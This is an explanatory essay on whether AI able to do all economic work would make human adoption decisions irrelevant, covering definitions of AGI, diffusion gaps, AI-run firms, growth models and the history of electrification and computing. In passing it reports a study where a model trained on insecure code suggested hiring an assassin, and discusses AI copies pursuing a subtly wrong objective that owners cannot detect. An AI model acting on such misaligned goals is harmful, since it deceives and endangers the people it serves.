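# Would AI that can do all economic work make human adoption irrelevant?

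## What does it mean to say that adoption would stop mattering?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that could do almost any work people do. Its effect on the economy would depend on its abilities and on whether anyone used it. Adopting earlier technologies usually took decades, because factory owners and office managers had to choose electric motors or computers, pay for them, and then rearrange work around them.

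Some writers on AI expect AGI to break with this history. They reason that a machine able to do everything a worker does could install itself, take a job as a new employee would, or staff a whole company and compete with firms that never bought it. A manager's hesitation would then not delay anything. Others reply that this confuses what AI could do with what people will get it to do or let it do. The two camps often talk past each other, largely because they mean different things by AGI, adoption and "irrelevant".

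### From a new model to a changed economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that people can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use such a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which can involve changes in how firms organise themselves, in social norms and in law.

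The legal scholar Paul Ohm (2026), reviewing their work in Jotwell, illustrates the sequence with an example from his own field. A laboratory creates the next version of a language model, which is invention. Someone uses it to build a better legal research tool, which is innovation. Law firms then take up the tool in large numbers, which is diffusion. Adoption is a single step within diffusion, such as one firm's partners agreeing to buy the tool. The new model changes the practice of law very little until many firms have bought the tool and their lawyers have changed how they work.

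The diffusion gap is the time between AI being able to do a given share of work and AI actually doing a large part of it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them, and gives even odds that it will last less than ten years. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) makes the same distinction for tasks, comparing the share that AGI could in principle perform with the share that firms hand over after accounting for cost, profit and the friction of changing. Not all of the gap is therefore due to firms being slow to adapt, since even a firm that knows what AI can do will keep a worker who costs less than running the AI.

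### Tool, worker, competitor

Imagine a law firm with forty lawyers, and three ways in which AI might enter its life.

When a law firm uses AI as a tool, its lawyers research faster, but nearly every benefit to the firm depends on its own decisions, such as which product to buy, who checks the output, how many juniors to hire next year, and whether to keep billing by the hour. Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), compares the knowledge worker of the near future to a crane operator, who leaves the heavy lifting to the machine but stays in control of it. He treats the reorganisation of work as a separate stage after early adoption, and expects it to be the slowest.

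AI can also be a drop-in worker, a system that takes over a job as a new employee would, without the firm having to reorganise around it. It reads the old files, asks colleagues how things are done, and sends its drafts to the same partner its human predecessor did. The firm still has to decide to take it on, but that is a single decision, much like replacing somebody who resigns, and it avoids most of the choices about how to reorganise.

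Whether AI can ever fill this role is disputed. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI agents will let firms skip careful evaluation and integration. Narayanan points out that factory owners once tried to replace steam engines with electric generators in this way and gained little. The comparison is limited because an AI with the full range of an employee's abilities could learn how a factory works, as a new employee can, while a generator could not.

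Finally, AI can be a competitor. In an AI-run firm, all the workers and managers are AI systems, whoever owns it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, stresses that such a firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as many times as its computing capacity allowed. Even if all forty lawyers refuse to use AI, their clients may leave for an AI-run rival that does the same work overnight for less. AI would then do the work anyway, and the lawyers' decision would determine little beyond whether their own firm survives.

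Nobody has a mature AI-run firm to study. Patel says he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, by the consultancy BCG, called the subject "nascent and conceptual" in 2025. People also still decide whether to adopt AI, though the decision has moved from the managers of existing firms to others. Somebody founded the AI-run law firm, somebody lent it money, and each client chose to trust it with a case.

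### How much work does AGI have to be able to do?

Whether human adoption would stop mattering depends on which definition of AGI one uses. Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The research organisation METR, in *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that run for months. Raising Alexander's threshold to 95% would halve the knowledge work left over.

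Other definitions are not based on jobs. *A Definition of AGI* defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that Google DeepMind's definition counts only non-physical tasks. An AI could meet these standards and still be unable to wire a house.

Economists tend to use stricter definitions. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, require the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform. Daniel Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, adds that the machines must perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes computers that can carry out all economically valuable work without human input, guidance or effort. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, specifies that the tasks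 include physical ones, which the AI performs through a robot.

The argument that adoption would stop mattering depends on this last kind of AGI, which can do every economically relevant task, including physical work, without human help. If AI could do only 90% of knowledge-work jobs, an AI-run delivery company could plan its routes and negotiate its contracts, but it would have to hire people to load and repair its vans, and it would rent warehouses that other people had built. These people could refuse, hold out for more money, or be in short supply. Going from 90% to 95% would reduce this dependence but not end it. The company would stop needing human labour only when AI could also do the loading, repairs and building.

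Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as automation makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, including ones that do not exist today, so AGI keeps getting harder to reach. This is true on the demanding definition, but it doesn't undermine the argument, because the new tasks count too and an AI that cannot do them is not yet AGI. It may mean that AGI will take longer than some people expect. In Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome depends largely on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people do. If there is, automation reaches it in finite time. If enough ever harder tasks keep appearing, there is always enough work for humans.

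Narayanan and Kapoor also have a more serious objection. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they object that this describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They are right, and ignoring this would prejudge the question, because AI that is already outperforming people at their jobs is already in use in those jobs.

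The remedy is to read "can do" narrowly. An AI can do a task if it would meet the required standard once someone gave it the necessary equipment, access and permission. This definition leaves open whether anyone will give it those things.

### When equipment can do the work of people

Unlike people, robots and chips can be made in factories. Economists call durable inputs to production capital, and *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) argues that AGI is capital because firms own it, it needs upkeep and investment, and it draws no wages. Capital in this sense includes factories, robots, power plants and compute, which is the capacity in chips, data centres and power that AI systems run on. Money to buy these things is finance, which is what Patel means by "capital" when he writes of turning capital into compute. A fund with a billion dollars to spend has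 added nothing to the world's capital until somebody has built the chips.

However, treating AGI as capital can mislead. Capital usually means a machine that makes a worker more productive, but AGI could be the worker. Steven Byrnes, defending his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, complains that many economists have one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and go wrong by applying them to something new. AGI seems to resemble capital in how people acquire it and labour in what it does.

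A little algebra shows why the combination matters. In the textbook picture, which the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* introduces for beginners, an economy produces output by combining capital and labour. One standard version is:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where L = H + M

Y is output, K is the equipment that workers use, L is labour, and A is how productively the economy combines equipment and labour. The exponent on labour is its share of income, two thirds, the figure Cunningham uses. H is the number of human workers, and M is the number of worker-equivalents that AI supplies. One worker-equivalent is the amount of AI and equipment that does the work of one average person.

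In the ordinary economy M is zero, and each addition of equipment raises output by less, because a crew of four has little use for a ninth excavator. Eight times the equipment with the same workforce gives only twice the output, since the cube root of eight is two. If people can build M as well, and AI supplies all the extra labour, then eight times the equipment and eight times the labour give eight times the output. Restrepo reaches a similar result with a different model, in which long-run output grows in line with compute.

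Cunningham gives the example of a labour supply that doubles every year. His draft says output would then rise by a third annually, but he assumes a labour share of two thirds, which implies a rise of about 59% (two to the power of two thirds is 1.59). He therefore understates his case. He grants that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

Adding H and M tacitly assumes that an AI worker-equivalent can replace a person in any job, which is a strong assumption. It holds under the demanding definition of AGI but not under the 90% definition. M also counts only AI that is in use. A country could have AGI in the fullest sense and still have an M close to zero because its firms were wary, its laws prohibited using it, or it had too few chips. The algebra shows what follows from a large M but doesn't explain how M becomes large.

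### Three claims in one phrase

"Adoption would become irrelevant" can mean at least three things:

- Existing firms need not adopt AI, because new AI-run firms can do the work in their place.
- No human being needs to decide anything, whether as manager, owner, lender, customer or lawmaker.
- The economy changes fast, over a few years and not over several decades.

The claim about existing firms is the most modest of these. It follows fairly directly from the idea of AI as a competitor, if someone starts a competing firm and the law allows it to trade.

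The claim that nobody needs to decide anything is far stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to an AI system, from power, which depends on what people connect it to and let it do. An AI may be capable of running a shipping line but have no ships, no bank account and no authority to acquire either. Even complete AGI is a matter of capability, so one would need a further argument that people could not or would not withhold power from it.

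How fast the economy changes is a separate question, and it can change rapidly even if existing firms remain important. Cunningham considers the objection that AGI would take 20 years to diffuse. He supposes that potential output doubles every year while actual output closes about 3.5% of the gap each year, a half-life of 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level and actual output has more than doubled. If the same assumptions hold for longer, actual output settles at about a twentieth of potential output but nearly doubles every year.

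The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a generous assumption about how much slow adopters could absorb. In the tenth year alone, the economy would add about 24 times its original size. A historical estimate of how slowly people adopt new technologies is no evidence that slow adopters could absorb that much.

The modest claim can also be true while the other two are false. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional retrospective, describes many companies that are still in the hands of slow adopters when automation becomes cheap, and that go out of business over the mid and late 2030s because they cannot compete on price. The same could happen to the forty lawyers. An investor spends two years deciding to back an AI-run rival, a regulator takes three more to license it, and clients move over one at a time while the rival's owners wait for data centres. After fifteen years the old firm closes,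 having never adopted anything. Its refusal did not keep AI out of legal work, but the change was slow and involved human decisions at every stage.

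## Why would such AI not have to wait for firms to adopt it?

Much of the delay in adopting a new technology is simply work that somebody has to do, and AGI on the demanding definition could do that work too. Byrnes, Patel and Alexander have each argued parts of the case that follows from this. Put together, it runs:

1. AGI can do every economically relevant task once somebody gives it the equipment, access and permission.
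2. New technologies spread slowly mainly because using them takes a lot of work, such as choosing a product, installing it and reorganising jobs around it.
3. That work consists of economically relevant tasks, so AGI can do it.
4. If a firm still refuses, AGI can do everything the firm does, so somebody else can set up a rival that AI runs.
5. AGI is cheap and plentiful enough for firms or their rivals to gain by using it.
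6. Some people with money want that gain, and the law lets them pursue it.

Conclusion: the reluctance of existing firms cannot hold up the change for long.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and premises 3 and 4 follow closely from it. The others are claims about the world. However capable the AI was, a shortage of chips would make premise 5 false and a ban would make premise 6 false. Premise 2 is doubtful because a firm may spend part of the delay waiting for somebody to agree. The conclusion is also limited to existing firms. Because premise 6 involves people, the argument cannot show that nobody needs to decide anything.

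### Hiring AI like a person

Byrnes thinks AGI will be able to enter the economy immediately, as skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants do. Patel (2025) quotes this comparison with approval in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. It is a reply to people who expect AI to spread slowly, who often say that new technologies take a long time to enter an economy. A surgeon who arrives from abroad, for example, finds out where things are, asks questions and adapts to the hospital, so the hospital doesn't have to be redesigned around her.

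Byrnes's comparison of AGI to immigrants works because the AGI he has in mind could learn a job after starting it. He means chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, such as found companies, pick up new skills and operate an unfamiliar robot after very little practice.

Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was textbook image classification and that his field could easily train a system to do it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides differently from the next one, and within days she will be doing something else. Building a training programme for each of these small tasks would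 cost more than it saved. A human assistant can learn such a task from a few corrections, and an AI that needed a training programme instead would be a tool, however well it classified slides.

Patel thinks firms would find it easier to take on an AI that could learn on the job than to hire a person. A new employee spends months working out how a firm operates. An AI could read all the firm's internal messages and shared files in minutes, and could directly absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring is also risky, because employers can't easily tell which applicants are good. But once one copy of an AI has done a job well, the employer can run another. Companies hire people all the time despite these problems, so Patel expects them to take on AI labour far more readily.

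Hiring could change a firm quite quickly even if nobody planned a reorganisation. If 15% of a firm's human staff left each year and the firm gave every vacancy to an AI, AI would hold half the jobs after a little over four years and 90% after about fourteen, without the firm dismissing anyone.

The comparison has some problems, though, because the surgeon needed a visa and a licence before she could operate. Kwon, Lee and Monras, whose study Noahpinion's *Roundup 86 unintended consequences* describes, found that extending work permission for foreign science and engineering graduates led to more new firms in the places where they settled, even though the government had not changed the graduates' ability.

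Patel's point about reading the files applies only to what people wrote down. Pedro Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, mentions a recent finding that workers hide more of their knowledge when their employer says it will use their data to train AI. New human employees also find gaps in the files, and fill them by watching and asking. An AI with the same abilities could do this too, but only as fast as its colleagues are willing to answer.

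An AI that is valuable because it learns a firm's ways is no longer quite the AI that somebody vetted, which weakens the point about vetted copies. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of a language model that researchers trained to write insecure code, and which went on to suggest that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. The firm could go back to the vetted version, but it would lose what the AI had learned.

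Copies also share their faults. Five hundred copies of one system may all misread the same tax rule at once, whereas human bookkeepers make different mistakes and catch many of each other's. Copying does remove the risk that a new hire will be worse than the last one. But an employer thinking of replacing a whole department faces the bigger risk that every copy will make the same mistake, and would be sensible to start with a few.

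### Letting AI do the installing

The hiring route assumes that AI fits into the firm as it is. Many firms would gain more by changing their systems and how they divide up work, and the adoption of earlier technologies stalled at this step. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander argues that AGI could make these changes too. A company that wanted computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and it might not have wanted to hire the extra staff. With AGI, the company could sign a contract one day and the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. It could even plan the training of the human staff.

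Alexander gives even odds that the diffusion gap will be under ten years and a 25% chance that it will be under three. Both figures rest on his weaker definition of AGI and cover only knowledge work, not jobs like building or nursing. He bases the ten-year figure on a rough comparison with personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than they did by nearly every measure he considers. He gives no 75% figure because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

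These estimates leave a lot of room for human decisions. Alexander gives the clearest account of AI installing itself, yet he thinks there is a 50% chance that this will take more than ten years, almost entirely because of regulation. He does think regulation could be overcome, since it delayed even Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years, and AI could build up a good record in jobs that need no government approval.

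He also expects AI to improve a lot while firms are still adopting it. He defines the superhuman gap as the time between AGI, in his sense, and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives this gap a 25% chance of lasting less than one year, 50% of less than four and 75% of less than ten. Because its median is four years, compared with ten for the diffusion gap, he concludes that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. The medians alone don't quite prove this, but if the two gaps vary independently, his figures imply a probability of roughly 60 to 70%.

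Alexander expects a short superhuman gap because AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. But those games have clear winners, and a computer can play millions of practice games against itself, whereas it can't practice merging two insurance companies millions of times. Alexander acknowledges that training data may be scarcer above the human level, and that AI could beat experts in some contests while remaining foolish in other ways.

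If he is right about the order of events, estimates of adoption time based on the personal computer are likely to be too long. A firm that bought a computer in 1985 had to do the hard parts of adoption itself, and the computer did not get better at helping. If a firm put off adopting human-level AI for four years, the AI available by then would be much better at planning the installation, and perhaps at persuading the board.

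However, work takes up only part of the time an installation needs. Suppose an insurer takes two years to replace its claims system, with eighteen months for building and testing and six for waiting on the auditors, the regulator and a staff vote. An AI that did all the work instantly would cut the project to six months, but a more capable AI would not shorten it further unless the people involved gave their answers sooner. They might well, since an AI could prepare better evidence for the auditors than the insurer's own staff can. Someone also has to give the AI access to every system it is supposed to change, which is a bigger step than buying office software.

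### Replacing the firms that refuse

A firm that refuses to use AI or give it access to its systems could still lose customers to firms run by AI. When an existing firm rents AI, the supplier earns a margin on the part of the work that AI does. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that an AI-run firm captures the entire output of the firm it displaces. The paper simulates only rented AI, and it lists competition between AI-run and human firms as its most consequential omission.

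In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that AI-run firms would win more because of how they are organised than because of their intelligence. A chief executive like Google's Sundar Pichai sees his company through filtered reports and a few meetings. An AI chief executive could put a copy of itself in each of the 30,000 middle-management posts that Patel attributes to Google, and those copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central version could then absorb what they had all learned. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing to improve that central version's decisions.

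If a successful company's staff were software, an investor could also copy the whole company and set it to work in another industry. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they consist of people, who are hard to copy. Patel doesn't think one giant firm must take over the economy, because a planner that never faces profit and loss can lose track of what customers want.

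Accountancy is a good test case because nearly all of the work is done on paper or screens. Suppose an investor founds an accountancy firm with no human staff. It runs 300 copies of an AI that can do bookkeeping, payroll and tax, and 3,000 in the weeks before the tax deadline. A firm with human staff would have to employ the extra people all year or turn clients away during the rush. The AI-run firm could charge a small bakery a fifth of what its current accountant charges, and answer the phone on Sundays. It would still need several things from people.

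| What it needs | Who has to agree | What AI can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The owner of each business whose accounts it wants | Offer low prices and a free trial |
| Data | Clients, their banks and their previous accountants | Sort out messy records once somebody releases them |
| Licences | Regulators and professional bodies | Prepare the application, and perhaps work under a licensed human |
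| Premises | A landlord, and the owner of a data centre | Do without offices, though not without compute |
| Finance | Investors, lenders and insurers | Keep costs low, so that the firm needs less money |

A new firm can meet most of these needs more easily than an existing firm can get its partners to agree to adopt AI, because the new firm can choose whom to ask. If nine investors refuse, it can still get money from a tenth. It can start with the few bakeries that care most about price, then use their accounts as evidence to persuade more cautious ones. The best reason to expect entry to be faster than adoption is that a new firm needs agreement only from the keenest investors and customers.

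A licence is an exception, since there may be only one regulator to ask, and data can be another. Patel expects a firm's specialised knowledge and data to become its main protection once anybody can copy good staff. He says General Motors could hire as many Tesla engineers as it liked and still lack Tesla's driving data. The bakery can presumably ask its old accountant for its own records, but the new firm cannot demand what the accountant knows about how hundreds of similar businesses fared over twenty years. *AI and the Economy*, a 2026 survey, says that AI both strengthens the advantages of established firms and makes it easier for newcomers to enter. The survey says the effect on competition depends on which effect is stronger, so it gives no general reason to expect newcomers to win.

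Inefficient firms can survive alongside much more efficient ones, although they close more often. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites Chad Syverson's finding that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a producer near the top gets 1.92 times as much output from the same inputs as one near the bottom. An AI-run accounting firm that charged a fifth of the usual price would have a far bigger advantage than those top producers have.

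The old practice could get into financial trouble long before most of its clients had left. Suppose it makes a 15% profit on its fees and cannot quickly reduce its rent or salaries. If a tenth of its remaining clients leave each year, it starts to lose money during the second year, while it still has more than four fifths of its original clients. It may recover by cutting staff or by adopting AI itself. Fear of new rivals could therefore push existing firms to adopt AI sooner, and the hiring and entry routes would then reinforce each other.

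### How well do AI workers work together?

Staffing a firm with AI takes more than copies that are good at their jobs, since they also have to work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which people and AI systems form competing firms. They separate competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers combine their efforts. In their introductory example, a firm of m workers produces this much per worker:

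L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^c ÷ (1+m)

L is the firm's competence and c is its coordination. The exponential part represents the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The part with c represents the benefit of building on colleagues' work, and the final division represents the attention that colleagues take up. If c is below 1, output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers. Most of the people in the example have a c of 0.75, so their ideal firm has six workers. With a c of 0.95, it would have 34. If c is 1 or above, a bigger firm is always more productive per worker.

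Competence in this example means being good at both coding and writing, and weakness in either drags it down. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would easily beat any of these people working alone. But if it coordinated no better than they do, six copies would produce about 11 units each, against 13.8 for each member of a mixed human team of six. If its coordination rose to 0.95 and its skills stayed the same, 34 copies would produce about 18 units each. (The AI would still have an advantage if a copy cost much less than a wage, which output per worker leaves out.)

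This explains why AI could look better than most employees for years and still be unable to replace a company. In the model, employment changes gradually while AI displaces workers inside mixed firms, but suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, describe these as scenarios, not forecasts, and admit that the formula above is somewhat ad hoc.

Today's AI systems are still poor at coordination, according to the studies Imas and colleagues cite. Teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks in one set of tests, and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70% in another. These results are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the best current models, but OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents on mathematical problems also report that the agents tend to revert to working separately. AGI on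 the demanding definition would have overcome this problem, because coordination is among the tasks people do. But it would only need to coordinate as well as people do, and that would be enough to make AI-run firms possible, not to make them enormous.

### What a firm does besides its tasks

All three routes treat a firm as a collection of tasks. Economists have long thought that firms also exist for other reasons. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they arise because using markets is costly, and Oliver Williamson later stressed the risks that contracts cannot deal with, such as a partner who exploits a gap in the agreement. A baker who could write a perfect contract for every hour of help she needed would have no reason to employ anybody.

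Serôdio bases an objection on this. In early industrial England, merchants gave wool to spinners and weavers who worked at home and were paid by the piece. A merchant could write a price per yard into the agreement, but not how to judge the fibre or train a new worker. Factories replaced this system partly because people working under one roof could learn these skills by example. Employment deals with a similar problem, in that a worker accepts a fixed wage and agrees to take instructions about things nobody can specify in advance, while the employer carries the risk and takes responsibility for the decisions.

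Serôdio argues that greater intelligence would not solve these problems. Even a superhuman AI could not write a complete contract with somebody whose effort and intentions it cannot observe. Each side would have to trust the other about the future, and intelligence does not automatically produce trust. He concludes that replacing all human labour would mean rebuilding the institutions around it, which has historically been slow.

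One reply is that an AI-run firm would have fewer of these problems. Patel claims that its staff would have no careers to pursue at the company's expense. Imas and colleagues point out that human firms become unwieldy because attention is limited, people lose information when they hand work over, and individuals have their own interests. Copies of one model can pass on their complete working state and pursue a common objective. The accountancy firm would therefore need much less of the supervision that a human practice pays for, since it would not employ anyone like Serôdio's worker, who conceals her effort.

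But the reply assumes that the AI pursues its owner's goals. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing an incomplete contract, because developers can't specify everything they want and so can't be sure what the AI is trying to achieve. A thousand copies with the same slightly wrong objective would coordinate well in pursuing it. The owner would also have trouble noticing the problem because, as Patel concedes, the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know almost nothing.

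Responsibility towards outsiders is even harder to automate. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that work done with AI may also be an action by the organisation, which someone has to evaluate, defend and stand behind. When the tax authority disputes the bakery's return, the owner wants someone who will answer for it and pay if it is wrong. An AI has no savings to lose, but the AI's owner could buy insurance or set aside money, and customers might come to trust that more than an accountant. Insurers would first want a record of how often such firms make mistakes, though, and that takes time to collect.

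Serôdio's objection is therefore stronger against instant change than against AI-run firms. It shows that firms would still have a purpose, but not that people would have to staff them. His historical cases also concern existing arrangements that people had to rebuild, whereas a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start. Like every firm, it would still depend on courts, insurers, banks and professional bodies, which it can't create for itself, so the delay would come more from the people firms deal with than from their own managers.

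### What both camps accept

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists points on which people from opposite sides of this debate agree. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and transforms the world within a few years. They use "strong AGI" to mean systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, faster and at lower cost. This is close to the demanding definition, though "virtually everything" leaves room for exceptions.

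They all expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI automates a task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another, and something else will then limit progress. AI will mostly be a tool, and industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust it and build what they need to use it. The *AI 2027* group adds that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if there is a long period in which it can do many jobs but not all.

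They also agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Such AI would adapt better than people do, so it would also be better at moving to new tasks as old ones disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor make a significant concession here, saying that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. But this agreement assumes that somebody has deployed the AGI, while the three routes are meant to show that deployment would follow automatically once the technology existed.

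The two sides also agree that people should not give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as technology companies. The *AI 2027* group thinks it may make sense to hand over important responsibilities later, once there is rigorous evidence that the AI systems are aligned or adequately controlled.

The *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree about how strong AGI would come about. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research, and its three members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can build it in a laboratory by making language models larger. They think AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it improves, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

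If they are right, human adoption would matter most before AGI existed. Hospitals, law firms and factories would have to use imperfect systems so that those systems could learn, and a firm that refused would slow the technology's development. The diffusion gap after AGI could then be very short, because much of the diffusion would already have happened.

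## Does the slow spread of past technologies apply to AI that can do all work?

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually point to history, above all to the electric motor. The case for fast change assumes that past delays consisted mostly of work that AGI could do. Economic historians have worked out in some detail why firms took so long to adopt electricity and computers, so this assumption can be checked against those two cases.

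### Forty-five years to electrify the factory

In 1899, twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) estimates that their share passed 50% in about 1919. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that steam engines supplied about 80% of this power in 1900 and electric motors about 78% by 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used one. The economic historian Paul David (1990) used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

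Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if few machines were in use, and when a shaft broke the whole room could stop. Early adopters of electricity put a motor where the engine had been. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 where one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill now got its power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor had not changed.

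Engineers next gave each group of machines a short shaft and its own motor, and finally gave every machine a motor. With no heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have a single storey and lighter walls. Managers could arrange the machines in the order the work required and change one department without stopping the rest.

According to figures Devine reproduces, output per hour in manufacturing rose by 28% between 1899 and 1919 and by 72% in the next ten years. Motors were only one reason for the faster growth. David and Wright point out that war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to other prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour.

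David argued that factories were slow to electrify mainly because replacing one that still worked did not pay. A motor in the basement was a modest purchase, but most of the benefit required a new building. The price of power did not fall substantially until after 1914, when utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and investors were putting money into large regional networks. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to lay out an electric factory for each industry, which they did by building many of them.

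A clever machine could have shortened only part of this delay. A brilliant engineer in 1895 might have designed the single-storey mill in an afternoon, but an owner whose four-storey mill was still sound would have kept it.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom came in the 1990s. Pethokoukis attributes the delay partly to the need for further inventions, such as the web and online commerce, and partly to the time firms took to learn how to use computers. Computers themselves spread faster. In a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 20% of American adults had adopted the personal computer within three years of the first mass-market model.

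In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how a useful technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. A firm that buys computers also has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and organize its records. This work is an investment because it pays off for years, but official statistics mostly don't count it as one.

Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year. For three years, ten of them stop making things and rebuild the firm's procedures around computers. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten are producing something valuable that the statistics don't count. In the fourth year all 100 make things again and produce 125 units. Measured productivity is now 25% above its original level, which overstates the gain because the statistics leave out the thirty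 person-years of work behind it. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that if the statistics had counted the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level.

The J-curve describes an investment but doesn't fix how long it takes. If AGI did the rebuilding, the firm could keep making 100 units throughout and might finish in months. Productivity across the economy could still dip if people assigned most of their new AI workers to rebuilding firms and few to making things for sale. Disappointing productivity figures just after AGI arrived would therefore be weak evidence that firms were failing to use it.

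### How long technologies take to reach a country

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and people may remember them because they were slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. The 2008 draft put the average at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any single technology.

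The data rarely show directly when a country started using something, so economists infer it from the shape of a curve. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, use the same approach. In simplified form, the curve is:

y = a + b × t + c × ln(t − v − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much a country uses a technology in year t, v is the year of its invention, and D is the adoption lag. The other letters are estimated constants. Use climbs steeply just after a country starts and then flattens out, so a country still on the steep part probably started recently and has a large D. A country that started early but never used the technology much has a low value of a.

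Fink and colleagues studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks.

These figures measure when a country begins to use a technology, not when most of its firms do, so they don't show how long a technology takes to transform an economy. They are also averages over rich and poor countries, and the rich ones typically adopted a technology 20 to 80 years before the global average. For both reasons, they are a poor guide to the diffusion gap in the country that builds AGI.

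The evidence for the apparent speed-up also has problems. 4G dates from 2009 and the data on it end in 2023, so they can't yet include a country that will take forty years to adopt it. The 4G figure also counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. And some fairly recent inventions have spread slowly. Solar panels took 56 years and electric cars 37, presumably because they cost more than the alternatives for much of that time.

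Still, Comin and Hobijn found that adoption sped up throughout the two centuries, starting long before digital technology. Extending Fink and colleagues' trend for rich countries to a technology invented in 2030 gives a lag of nine or ten years. That estimate deserves little weight, since the year of invention explains only a fifth of the variation in lag among those countries.

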